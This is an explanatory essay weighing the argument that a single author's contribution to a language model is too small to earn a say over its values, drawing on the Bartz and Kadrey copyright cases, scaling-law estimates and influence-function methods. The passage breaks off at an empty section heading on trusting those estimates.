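# The objection that one author's work barely changes an AI model and so earns no say over its values

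## The creators' claim, and how a written work enters a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are trained on an enormous amount of text, including websites, computer code, journalism, forum posts and millions of books. Image generators are trained in a similar way on pictures. Companies gathered much of this material without asking the people who made it. Some of those people, and others who speak for them, argue that the companies owe creators not only money but also a say in the models' values, because the creators helped to make the models.

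One objection to this is that no single author has earned a part in deciding anything about a model, because it trains on trillions of words and leaving out any one author's books would barely change it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on facts about training, which researchers have begun to measure, and on older moral questions about what people deserve for a small contribution to a large joint effort. To judge it, a reader needs to know exactly what the creators claim and what happens to a book when a company trains a model on it.

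### The claim

The strongest short version of the creators' claim is that companies make these models out of people's works and then decide what the models value, so the people who supplied the works should share in that decision. This is a contribution-based claim because it rests only on having helped to make the model. The claimant does not have to show that the model harmed her, that she uses it, or that she lives in the country whose laws govern it. Why helping to make something should earn anyone a part in running it is a separate, contested question.

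Research on public participation in AI gives the first step some support. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, cites work that partly credits the strength of modern systems to the many "co-designers" who generated their data. According to the same work, these contributors often do not recognise that they contributed. This limits the support, because designers in the ordinary sense know that they are designing something.

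In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote that AI rests on books, songs, artwork, journalism and code "spanning generations", and that companies mostly took this work without permission, acknowledgment or compensation. He concluded from this that the public should own half the stock of the largest AI companies and vote with it. One Project's *How to Make AI* also calls for the public to hold governing stakes, and asks whose objectives AI should serve, given whose knowledge and creative output trained it.

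In both proposals, the public as a whole holds the power. A novelist who had written four novels would have the same say as her neighbour. The individual form of the claim goes further and gives her standing because she wrote particular books. The objection is to this individual form.

Creative workers mostly demand something other than a say over an AI model's values. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 people working in visual art and design, writing and programming about the "3 Cs" that have become a rallying cry: consent to training, credit for the work, and compensation. The researchers concluded that such workers need representation in discussions of generative AI, both inside companies and in government, because the technology puts their careers at risk. That claim rests on how the technology affects them. The Creators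 Coalition on AI, which launched with more than 500 signatories from film, television and media according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026), wants to shape how Hollywood adopts AI. That would give creators a say over an industry's practices but could leave the values of any given model unchanged.

The political theorist Markus Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, separates the case for sharing AI's benefits from the case for controlling the models. In his view, the argument from training data shows that companies should share the benefits fairly, which a basic income or a capital grant might achieve without changing who controls the models. He bases the case for control on the democratic principle that people should have a say about decisions that apply to them. That principle covers a teenager who has published nothing but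 talks to a chatbot every day, while it barely applies to a novelist who never uses one. If Furendal is right, creators need a further argument to get from having their work used in training to having a say over the model.

### Payment, credit, withdrawal and a say

A say means a recognised part in deciding how a model behaves and what it favours, such as a vote or a seat on a decision-making body. People easily confuse it with other things creators want, but an author can have any of those without having a say.

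In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, will pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 titles, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). An author who accepts the money gains no say in how Claude answers. The settlement compensates authors for the way Anthropic got their books, not for their contribution to the model, because an earlier ruling in the same case had found the training lawful and the acquisition of pirated copies unlawful.

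Credit names the author as a source, and Kyi and colleagues report that studies have found creative workers willing to give up some pay to get it. Consent concerns whether a work goes into training, and withdrawal concerns whether it can come out again. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), a group of artists and researchers, looked at organisations that artists run for themselves and found that even there, artists' control tends not to extend to the model. Their best example is a choral dataset that Serpentine, a London gallery, built with 15 UK choirs. The choirs agreed to the training, and the project had a data steward and legal advisers. Yet the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition closes. Withdrawal also faces a technical obstacle, since a trained model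 "does not forget on request" when an artist takes a file out of an archive.

Sanders's bill would give the public both money and power over AI companies, but Congress could pass either part without the other. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. A separate seven-member commission would use the public's voting shares to block company decisions that hurt people.

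### One novel on its way into a model

Companies seldom disclose what they did with a particular book, but a lawsuit made some of this public. Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company handled their books. Judge William Alsup found that at least one work by each of the three went through every phase he described. Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* can serve as an example.

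The book entered Anthropic's files several times. The company downloaded three copies from three pirate libraries, and later it bought print books in bulk, including this one, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept all these copies in a central library of millions of volumes. A book in the library was used to train a model only if engineers selected it. They browsed the collection, sometimes opening individual books, and copied the sets they thought best into a "data mix", the blend of sources on which a given model trains. They compared mixes with more books, fewer books and different books. Alsup found that Anthropic came to value books like this one highly for the quality of their writing, because customers wanted Claude to write well. He added that the company could have managed without them, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing.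 The first step of the creators' claim still holds, since companies did make the models out of such works, though partly because doing so was cheaper.

In the next step, cleaning, software removed headers, footers and page numbers, and Anthropic could also delete duplicates or whole categories of books. Anthropic then converted the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so "lock" might be one token and "unlockable" three. A fixed dictionary gives each token a number, so the training software receives *The Lost Night* as a long sequence of numbers.

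An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a novel of 90,000 words comes to roughly 120,000 tokens. Alsup's order describes training across trillions of word fragments. The Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is the length of about 300 million such novels.

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the simple example of the function 2*x* + 5, in which 2 and 5 are the parameters. Changing them changes the result for the same *x*. A modern model has billions of parameters. Before training, they are random numbers, and the output is gibberish.

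Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, changes those numbers by making the model predict text. The software feeds the model a stretch of the novel, and the model assigns each token in the dictionary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token Bartz actually wrote. Nobody has to label anything, because the text is "both the input and expected output", in the Copyright Office's definition as quoted by HHR Art Law (2025).

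A number called the loss records how bad the prediction was. For a single token the usual formula is

loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the text runs "she turned the key in the" and the next word is "lock". If the model gave "lock" a probability of 0.20, the loss is about 1.61. Had it given 0.21, the loss would be about 1.56. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction would score zero.

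The software then works out, for every parameter, whether nudging it up or down would lower the loss, and by how much. Each parameter moves a little in the helpful direction:

new value = old value − (step size × slope)

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, and the step size is a small number that the engineers choose. Developers use more elaborate versions of this rule, all with the same basic form. So training on a sentence of Bartz's shifts a huge number of parameters by tiny amounts, which makes sentences like hers slightly more probable.

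Even then, her sentence affects the model only in combination with other text. Training software cuts documents into stretches of perhaps a few thousand tokens, shuffles them, and computes each adjustment from a batch that can hold millions of tokens. A page of *The Lost Night* may share its batch with a tax form, some Python code and an argument about bicycle tyres, and the adjustment is an average over all of it. The next batch then adjusts the parameters that result. After many thousands of rounds, no group of parameters belongs to the novel, and nobody can identify Bartz's part of the model.

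This blending has exceptions, because a model can sometimes reproduce long passages of a training text, which researchers call memorization. The plaintiffs contended that Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost word for word, and Alsup assumed this in his ruling. He also noted that there was filtering software between the models and the public, and that the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy.

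### From predicting text to having values

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, and the model is trained to predict them. Raters also mark the better of two answers. The company uses their choices to train a scoring system, then adjusts the model towards answers that score highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies also write principles for the model to follow and use them in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec.

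A model's values are the stable tendencies in what it favours, refuses, recommends and treats as important. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has feelings or beliefs. Suppose a woman asks what to do about her father, who has early dementia and refuses to leave his house. One model might begin with the father's right to choose and suggest ways to make the house safer. Another might begin with the risk of a fall or a fire and with her own exhaustion, and advise her to start visiting care homes. A third might set out both courses and decline to recommend either. All three could have every medical fact right and still differ in how much weight they give to independence, safety and the daughter's own life. One answer is little evidence of a model's values, but if the model leans the same way across hundreds of similar questions, that leaning is one of its values. Millions of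 people ask for this kind of advice, so it matters who influenced that leaning.

Many people shape a model. Authors supply the text for pretraining, including whatever it contains about fathers, daughters and old age. Engineers choose which text to include and in what proportions, and they also design the later training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that includes a discussion of community control over AI, treats that selection as itself a matter of values, since it can affect a model's behaviour and biases. In post-training, other people write example answers, rate the model's responses and write the guiding principles.

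The company usually hires or instructs everyone on this list except the people who wrote the pretraining text. A rater follows guidelines and knows that her choices will shape a model, whereas Bartz wrote *The Lost Night* for thriller readers. Authors also have little influence over how companies use their finished work. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes creators who see companies scrape their writing, or see their own publishers license it without their consent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues that consulting people about pretraining data is unlikely to be practical for large models because there is too much of it, and suggests adding public input at later stages. Authors could take part then too, but they would be deciding about a different stage of training from the one that used their books.

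## The objection and its four premises

### What the companies argued

AI companies made this objection while arguing about money. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023 over the use of its articles. OpenAI (2024) replied on its website the following month that models learn from "the enormous aggregate of human knowledge". It said that news as a whole was therefore a tiny part of the training data, and that no single source, including the Times, was significant for what a model is meant to learn. The two sides had been negotiating a partnership until shortly before the suit. OpenAI disclosed that it had told the newspaper during those talks that the Times's articles had not contributed meaningfully to existing models and would not do much for future ones. As the buyer, OpenAI had an obvious motive to say this, though it may still be true.

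OpenAI claimed only that a single source is insignificant to a model's "intended learning". The Times had evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, and OpenAI called such memorization a rare failure, more common when the same text appears many times in the training data. So a source could be insignificant in OpenAI's sense and still leave recognisable passages in the model. The Times has also published far more text than any novelist, so if it barely matters to a model, a single thriller is unlikely to matter more.

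Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, applied the same reasoning to individual creators in an interview with The Verge in September 2024. He said that creators and publishers tend to overestimate how much their particular work is worth to AI. He added that if some objected, Meta would leave their work out, and he did not expect that to change the outcome much. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent asked, in the title of a newsletter written in response, whether Zuckerberg was right that "your specific creative work has no value to AI".

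Meta's lawyers put the point most strongly in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. In Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), they wrote that language models need astronomically large volumes of text, and that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution". They inferred that the authors' books had no significant or determinable economic value as training data and that no market for licensing them could form, which would mean Meta had not harmed such a market by taking the books without paying.

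None of these statements answered a demand for a say in a model's values. Using them against such a demand applies a claim about money to a question about power. The price of a book as training data depends on what a buyer would pay for one more book, and it is not obvious that a right to vote on a model's behaviour depends on the same thing. Using the statements this way also applies a claim about performance to a question about values. The companies were talking about how well a model works. A book could affect how the model advises a woman whose father has dementia without changing how well the model works, or it might affect neither.

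### The argument step by step

Applied to a say, the argument has four premises:

1. A creator's claim to a say rests on what her work contributed to the model.
2. What a work contributed is its removal difference, meaning how much the model would change if the company left that one work out of training.
3. For any one creator, that difference is negligible.
4. A negligible contribution gives nobody a claim to a say.

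If all four premises are true, no individual creator has earned a say by helping to make the model. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

Creators supply the first premise themselves, but they could mean two things by it. A novelist might think that her claim grows with the amount she contributed, or that any contribution gives her the same claim, much as a citizen's right to vote does not depend on how much tax she pays. If she means the second, she can accept the first premise and deny the last.

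The premise about removal turns the vague word "contributed" into something measurable. Let *M* stand for any measure of a model, such as its score on a test, its loss on some text, or how often it recommends a care home. Then, for a work *w*:

removal difference of *w* = *M*(model trained on everything) − *M*(model trained on everything except *w*)

Researchers call this the leave-one-out effect and can estimate it without training the second model. The result depends on the choice of *M*. Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night* could have a removal difference of zero on an arithmetic test and a larger one on a test of how well the model continues thrillers. The formula also holds everyone else's work fixed, so the comparison model for Bartz is still trained on every other author's thrillers, and the comparison model for another thriller writer is still trained on hers.

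The claim that the difference is negligible is factual, and it is the part of the argument that the companies defended. But they did not define "negligible" precisely. It can mean that nobody can detect the difference, or that people can detect it but have no reason to care. Almost any difference is negligible in the first sense if the test is crude enough.

The last premise is a moral one. Meta did not need to defend it, because its case required only that a negligible contribution has no price. People who use Meta's argument to deny authors a say over a model's values have to defend the premise.

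### How far the conclusion reaches

People could draw three conclusions from one work's small effect on a model, and each needs different support. The first is that companies owe authors no payment. None of the four premises is about payment, and a company can owe money for reasons unrelated to a book's effect on a model, as Anthropic did for its pirated copies.

The premises support only the conclusion that no individual creator has a claim to a say. They do not rule out any claim based on how a model affects people, which is the basis Furendal prefers.

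The objector needs a further argument to reach the much broader conclusion that creators have no claim to a say even together, because a group can make a large difference when none of its members does. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 books scores 80 on some test. It still scores 80 if the company leaves out any one book, but only 74 if the company leaves out all of them. Each book then has a removal difference of zero, while the 10,000 together have a removal difference of 6. The objector could reply that a group has a claim only if some member has one, but that is hard to believe as a general rule. A choir can earn its fee even if nobody in the audience would have missed any one singer. Even if the group has a claim, Bartz would not automatically get a vote of her own, since a writers' union or an elected panel might hold the say on behalf of everyone.

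People also confuse the objection with the complaint that an author's work is replaceable. Judge Alsup came close to that complaint when he noted that Anthropic could have hired staff writers instead of using books like Bartz's. A company would test for replaceability by swapping one work for another, but it finds a removal difference by taking the work out without replacing it. The results can differ a good deal. Suppose the training data contains one manual on repairing harmoniums. Without it, the model's advice on harmoniums might be useless, although any competent repairer could have written an equally good one. Removing a poem that only one person could have written, on the other hand, might change nothing measurable.

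The objection that an author hasn't earned a say is different from the complaint that her say would change nothing. If every title in the Anthropic settlement carried a vote, a single vote would almost never decide anything, even if the voter's book had changed the model greatly. But a novelist with one of five seats on a panel could sway its decisions even if her books had done nothing for the model.

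### One book in *Kadrey v. Meta*

*Kadrey* is the case in which a company argued the factual premise at greatest length. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out the facts. Meta trained its Llama language models on books it had downloaded from "shadow libraries", online collections that offer books free whether or not they are under copyright. It downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued.

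Meta asked Chhabria to rule that this was fair use, a doctrine in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair, and the most important is usually its effect on the market for the copied work. The worth of a single book came up in the case under that factor.

According to a Vanity Fair article that Vincent quotes, one of Meta's expert witnesses found that a single book in pretraining changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models.

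Noise is a serious problem when measuring differences this small. Two training runs on the same data can produce models with slightly different scores because of the random starting values and the shuffling. On a benchmark of 3,000 questions, 0.06% is fewer than two questions, and a second run could easily move the score by more than that. Vincent endorses a criticism by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who objected to people quoting the figure without considering this variation, the size of the model, the length of the training or the details of the benchmark.

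The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit. It supports the claim that one book's effect on performance was too small for these tests to detect, but not the stronger claim that the book had no effect. It also covers only performance on standard benchmarks. It could not show whether a book changed how a model weighs an old man's independence against his safety unless one of the benchmarks measured something similar.

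Another way to look for traces of a single book is to test whether a model has memorized it. Chhabria recorded that Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce the authors' books, and could get no model to produce more than 50 tokens of any of them. The authors' own expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to reproducing the text. Fifty tokens is about 0.04% of a 120,000-token novel. But Meta had trained its models not to reproduce such text, so the result partly reflects that training.

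### Whole collections of books

Meta's staff tested whole collections of books using ablations, in which engineers train one model with a body of text and another without it, then compare the two. Business Insider's Barr and Dixit reported in April 2025 that adding the collections had raised Llama's scores by 4.5% to 6% on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. These gains are also subject to noise, but they are at least 75 times the ceiling for a single book.

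A hundred books at 0.06% each would add up to 6%, the larger reported gain, and shadow libraries hold vastly more than a hundred books. So either the average book adds much less than 0.06%, or books overlap so heavily that their separate effects do not add up, and probably both are true. The objector can therefore claim that a typical book affects performance even less than Meta's expert allowed. But a few books could still matter far more than the rest, and a small average effect is no reason to think that the collection as a whole was negligible.

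Meta's staff acted as though books in bulk mattered a great deal. One employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and the head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. In the *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the authors' lawyers wrote that Meta first downloaded LibGen, a large shadow library, to find out whether books were valuable enough as training data to license, and planned to license them if they were. Meta dropped that plan in the spring of 2023, after negotiations with publishers had gone badly and the question had reached Zuckerberg, and trained on the pirated copies instead.

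The authors' lawyers also quoted an internal warning that licensing even a single book would mean "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". A book with almost no value as training data could apparently still matter as a precedent.

Meta's lawyers argued that copying each book in full was reasonable because Llama needed complete texts, and also that each book contributed next to nothing. Chhabria accepted the first point, reasoning that a whole book does more to train a model than half of one. The two arguments are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because cutting every book in half would remove half of an enormous collection, while dropping one book would remove almost none of it. But this defence concedes that the books together matter.

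The authors had the opposite difficulty. To show that Meta had no need to pirate books, their lawyers pointed out that it had built models without LibGen, and said the pirated books made its models only "marginally better" than some competitors'. Repeating that argument would be awkward for creators claiming a say over the models' values, because they would want to show how much their books contributed.

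### What the judge decided

Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use on June 25, 2025, but he did not base the decision on how little one book contributes. The authors mainly argued that Meta had harmed the market for licensing their books as training data. Meta replied that individual books had negligible value for training. It added that authors usually hold the relevant rights themselves, so a developer would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of separate negotiations.

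Chhabria rejected the authors' theory as circular. Anyone whose work is copied without payment loses the fee she might have charged for that use. If this loss counted as market harm, the copyright holder would win on that factor in every case. So it did not matter whether a licensing market existed or was likely to develop. Anyone who cites *Kadrey* as a ruling that one book is worth nothing to a model misreads it.

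He found more merit in a theory that the authors had barely argued, which he called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of competing books, and these may take sales from human writers even if they copy nobody's sentences. Chhabria wrote that this harm should be measured against a world in which language models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books. In the formula above, this means removing all the copyrighted books at once. He expected that a model trained only on public domain books would "lag significantly behind".

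Neither side had shown how far behind a model would be without the books. Chhabria relied on evidence that books improve a model's creativity and its handling of long texts, and on the general rule that models improve with more data. The authors had offered nothing on how the threat to their own sales would differ if developers could not copy their books, which was part of why they lost.

Creators cannot simply apply Chhabria's comparison to the question of whether they earn a say over a model's values. Fair use law directs judges to consider what would happen if similar copying became widespread, so it makes sense for them to consider many books together. Someone asking what Bartz has earned may have reason to consider her book alone. Chhabria did, however, write that even if a particular book was worth too little to justify negotiating over it, developers would presumably still want to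 license large numbers of books at once. Vincent had argued two months earlier that the right group size depends on how well creators can organise.

The ruling bound only the thirteen authors. Chhabria wrote that companies which train on copyrighted works without permission will probably be breaking the law in most cases. He said these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and failed to develop the evidence for the right one. He also left open their separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated copies to others while downloading its own. *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells' AI case tracker, lists the lawsuit as active.

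Meta also faces a newer suit from five publishers, including Hachette and Macmillan, according to Fortune (2026). Meta has promised to fight it and notes that courts have found training on copyrighted material can be fair use. Publishers represent many authors at once, so arguing that one book contributes little may help Meta less against them.

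## Measuring what changes when one work is removed

Meta's expert looked for the effect of a single book in benchmark scores and could only establish that it was at most 0.06%. Researchers use other methods to estimate the effect of an average book or to try to trace a particular text's influence on a particular answer.

### What an exact measurement would require

To find the exact removal difference of *The Lost Night*, a company would have to train the second model from scratch without the novel, because a finished model has already learned from it. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's loss on a chosen piece of text as the measurement, *M*.

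The company would also have to decide what to take out. Anthropic held several copies of the novel, so deleting one file would test almost nothing. Even with every copy gone, a model could still learn some of the same things from reviews and plot summaries, which normally stay in the training data because other people wrote them.

The noise between training runs complicates the measurement further. A number called the seed controls the random starting values and the shuffling, so an exact definition has to average over seeds:

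removal difference of *w* = average *M* over runs with *w* − average *M* over runs without *w*

Nobody measures how removing one work changes a large model. Each title would need a separate pretraining run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the Anthropic settlement alone covers more than 482,000 titles. One run per title would not be enough, because differences in random seeds would change the model more than removing the book would.

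### An estimate for an average novel

Researchers have trained hundreds of smaller models to find out how loss falls as the amount of training text grows. The formulas they fit to the results are called scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best known in 2022, after training more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each. For a model of fixed size, it has the form

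*L*(*D*) = *E* + *B*/*D*^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. The term *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from having only *D* tokens. It shrinks as *D* grows, but more and more slowly.

Removing a work of *n* tokens reduces *D* to *D* − *n*. When *n* is tiny compared with *D*, the rise in loss is close to *n* times the slope of the curve:

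rise in loss ≈ β*Bn*/*D*^(β+1) = β × (*B*/*D*^β) × (*n*/*D*)

In the last version, *n*/*D* is the work's share of the training text, *B*/*D*^β is the loss that more text could still remove, and β reflects diminishing returns.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the precise constants *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.2849 in comments in the original paper's source file. A novel of 120,000 tokens makes up 8 billionths of a training set of 15 trillion, and for a set that size *B*/*D*^β is about 0.072. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by β gives the rise in loss when the novel is removed, about 0.00000000016, or roughly 2 in 10 billion. If the model trained with the novel gave the right next word a probability of 0.20, a change of that size would lower it to about 0.19999999997.

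Other constants give similar answers. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, so they refitted the law to 240 results read off one of the paper's graphs. Their values, *B* = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658, lower the estimate to about 1 in 10 billion. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted the same law to new training runs, and their constants give about 5 in 10 billion. They found that this form predicted larger models poorly and preferred one that lets model size and data interact. Their preferred form gives about 3 in 10 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters.

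All these figures apply the laws far beyond the range in which they were tested. Fifteen trillion tokens is 30 times the largest amount that Hoffmann's team used, and Ajroldi and colleagues are confident in extrapolating by only about a factor of ten. The exact digits therefore mean little, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of millions for the novel's effect to be easy to detect.

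A more serious limitation is that the formula treats all tokens alike. It gives the same result for 120,000 tokens of Bartz, tax forms or Python code. The loss it predicts is also an average over a broad sample of text, so it could miss a larger effect on one kind of text or advice.

### How much identical training runs differ

Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model with about 50 million parameters five times, changing only the random seed. The final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0027, which is about 16 million times the first estimate for the novel. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger standard deviation, 0.0082, for a model with 300 million parameters trained on much less text.

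Bigger models vary too. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training models with less precise arithmetic, repeated one training recipe three times on a model with 8 billion parameters and three times on a model with 31.6 billion, using a trillion tokens per run. The losses on text kept out of training differed by up to 0.064% for the smaller model and 0.04% for the larger. For a model with a loss of about 2, that is a gap of roughly 0.001, still about six million times the estimated effect of removing one novel. By Hoffmann's constants, a company would have to leave out some 700 billion tokens, or almost six million such novels, to raise the loss by that much.

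Benchmark scores varied even more. The steadiest benchmark that the study lists separately is a test of reading comprehension, and the larger model's scores on it still differed by 0.7% between runs. That is more than ten times the maximum that Meta's expert gave for a single book.

Averaging over many runs would reduce this noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.001, a company would need more than 70 trillion runs with the novel, and as many without it, to reduce the uncertainty to the size of the effect. Using the same seed for both models would probably not solve the problem. Removing a novel changes which texts share a batch, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation between runs.

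The objector is therefore right that nobody could detect how removing an average book changes a model's average loss, but the change is probably not zero. Noise between training runs hides the book's effect without cancelling it, because the noise raises the loss as often as it lowers it, while the book shifts the loss in the same direction on average.

Larger bodies of text leave a pattern that is detectable despite random variation between training runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared small models trained with different seeds and examined what whole domains of text contributed at different stages of training. The broad pattern was similar across seeds, except in one run where training had failed.

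### More data makes each work matter less

A scaling law gives one rate of decline for all text. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, asked whether individual training examples follow a rule of their own. In one experiment they took 1,000 film reviews, and for each review they trained simple models on random sets of other reviews, with and without it. The sets ranged from 100 to 1,000 reviews, and the researchers averaged 1,000 comparisons at each of ten sizes. They found that an example's average value followed

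value ≈ *c*/*k*^α

where *k* is the number of other examples in the training set, and *c* and α differ from one example to the next. The rule explained more than 90% of the variation across three datasets and three kinds of model.

The exponent α was most often between 1 and 1.5. Doubling the training set halves an example's value when α is 1 and cuts it by almost two thirds when α is 1.5. Hoffmann's scaling law implies an average exponent of β + 1, or about 1.28, which is within this range.

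Since the exponents differ, the ranking of examples can change as the dataset grows. Suppose one review is worth ten times as much as another in a set of 100, but its exponent is 1.5 and the other's is 1. At 10,000 reviews the two are worth the same, and beyond that the second is worth more. Covert and colleagues saw such reversals in practice. They picked the 20 reviews their rule rated most useful for a training set of 100. Adding these to a set of that size raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.0 for reviews picked at random. Adding them to a set of 1,000 raised it by only 0.06 points, less than half the gain from reviews picked for that size.

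They also found that the same example often helped in one training set and did harm in another, so a work's contribution, measured this way, depends partly on the other works in the set.

These were small experiments with simple models, and the researchers measured only overall error. But if large language models follow the same rule, a company can shrink every author's removal difference by training on more text. By Hoffmann's constants, removing one novel from a training set of 10 billion tokens would make about 12,000 times as much difference as removing it from a set of 15 trillion. The author wrote the same book and the company used it in the same way in both cases, but an objector who equates contribution with removal difference has to accept that she contributed about 12,000 times less to the second model.

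### Influence functions

Measuring a particular book's effect on a particular answer requires a different tool, an influence function, which estimates how a model's loss on one query would change if one example had been missing from training. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the method from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

The derivation starts with a trained model whose parameters, θ, give the lowest possible average loss over *m* training examples. Now give one example, *z*, a little extra weight, ε. The parameters must then minimise

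average loss + ε × (loss on *z*)

Each example already has a weight of 1/*m* in the average, so setting ε to −1/*m* removes *z* altogether.

At the lowest point of a curve, the slope is zero. The extra weight adds a slope of ε*g*<sub>z</sub>, where *g*<sub>z</sub> is the gradient of the loss on *z*: a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The parameters have to move until the total slope is zero again. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves, which a table called the Hessian, *H*, records. For every pair of parameters, it holds the amount by which the slope for one changes as the other moves. A small shift Δ in the parameters changes the slope by *H*Δ, and this has to cancel the added slope, so

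Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹*g*<sub>z</sub>

Removing *z* therefore shifts the parameters by about (1/*m*)*H*⁻¹*g*<sub>z</sub>. To find what this does to the loss on a query *q*, multiply the shift by the query's own gradient, *g*<sub>q</sub>:

change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*m*) × *g*<sub>q</sub> · *H*⁻¹*g*<sub>z</sub>

A positive result means that the model would do worse on the query without *z*, so *z* was helping.

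For example, a model might have a single parameter, θ, which it gives as its guess in every case, and a loss equal to half the squared error. Trained on the numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, it guesses their average, 5, and *H* is 1. The slope of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will shift the guess by −4/5, to 4.2. Retraining on the other four numbers gives 4. For a query whose correct answer is 3, the slope is 5 − 3 = 2, so the formula predicts a change in loss of 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6. The true change is −1.5. Including the 9 made the model worse at predicting 3, and the formula's estimate of the harm was nearly right. The estimate would be closer with more numbers, because removing one would be a smaller change.

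Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as a measure of how strongly the other training examples resist the removal of *z*. Removing a text makes more difference when few other examples pull the parameters in the same direction. The formula also gives more influence to examples that the model predicts badly.

The last step works for any smooth measurement of the model, not only loss. Researchers could measure the difference between the probabilities that a model gives to two replies to the daughter of the man with dementia, one recommending a care home and the other suggesting ways to make his house safer. The formula would then estimate how much a given text had pushed the model towards either reply.

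For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing only its effect on particular gradients. They checked the results on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. They chose one image that the model had misread and found the 500 training images with the most estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model 500 times, leaving out a different one of those images each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

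### TRAK, TrackStar and MAGIC

Researchers later developed methods to make such estimates practical for larger models. A gradient for one training text contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, and a company would need one for every text. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list by multiplying it by a table of random numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. TRAK then treats the trained model as if it were linear, which makes influence easy to calculate, and averages the results over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

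Tyler Chang and colleagues (2025) designed TrackStar for pretraining data. It also compresses gradients and adjusts them for curvature, but then scales them all to the same length so that a few texts with unusually large gradients don't rank highest for almost every query. This scaling makes TrackStar better suited to ranking texts than to measuring how much a model would change without one of them, which is the measurement the objection depends on.

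Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's MAGIC (2025) works backwards through the actual training run to calculate how a slight change in one example's weight would have carried through every later update to the final model. It does not assume that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. In tests on models much smaller than commercial ones, its predictions came very close to the results of retraining. The predictions apply to one particular run, with its own seed and order of texts, and the method needs enough information to replay that run.

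Software now makes the gradient methods practical on very large models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on a 110-billion-parameter model using four graphics processors. Each test covered 512 passages of 512 tokens, about as much text as two novels. Applying the same methods to a training set of trillions of tokens would be a vastly larger job.

### How far to trust the estimates

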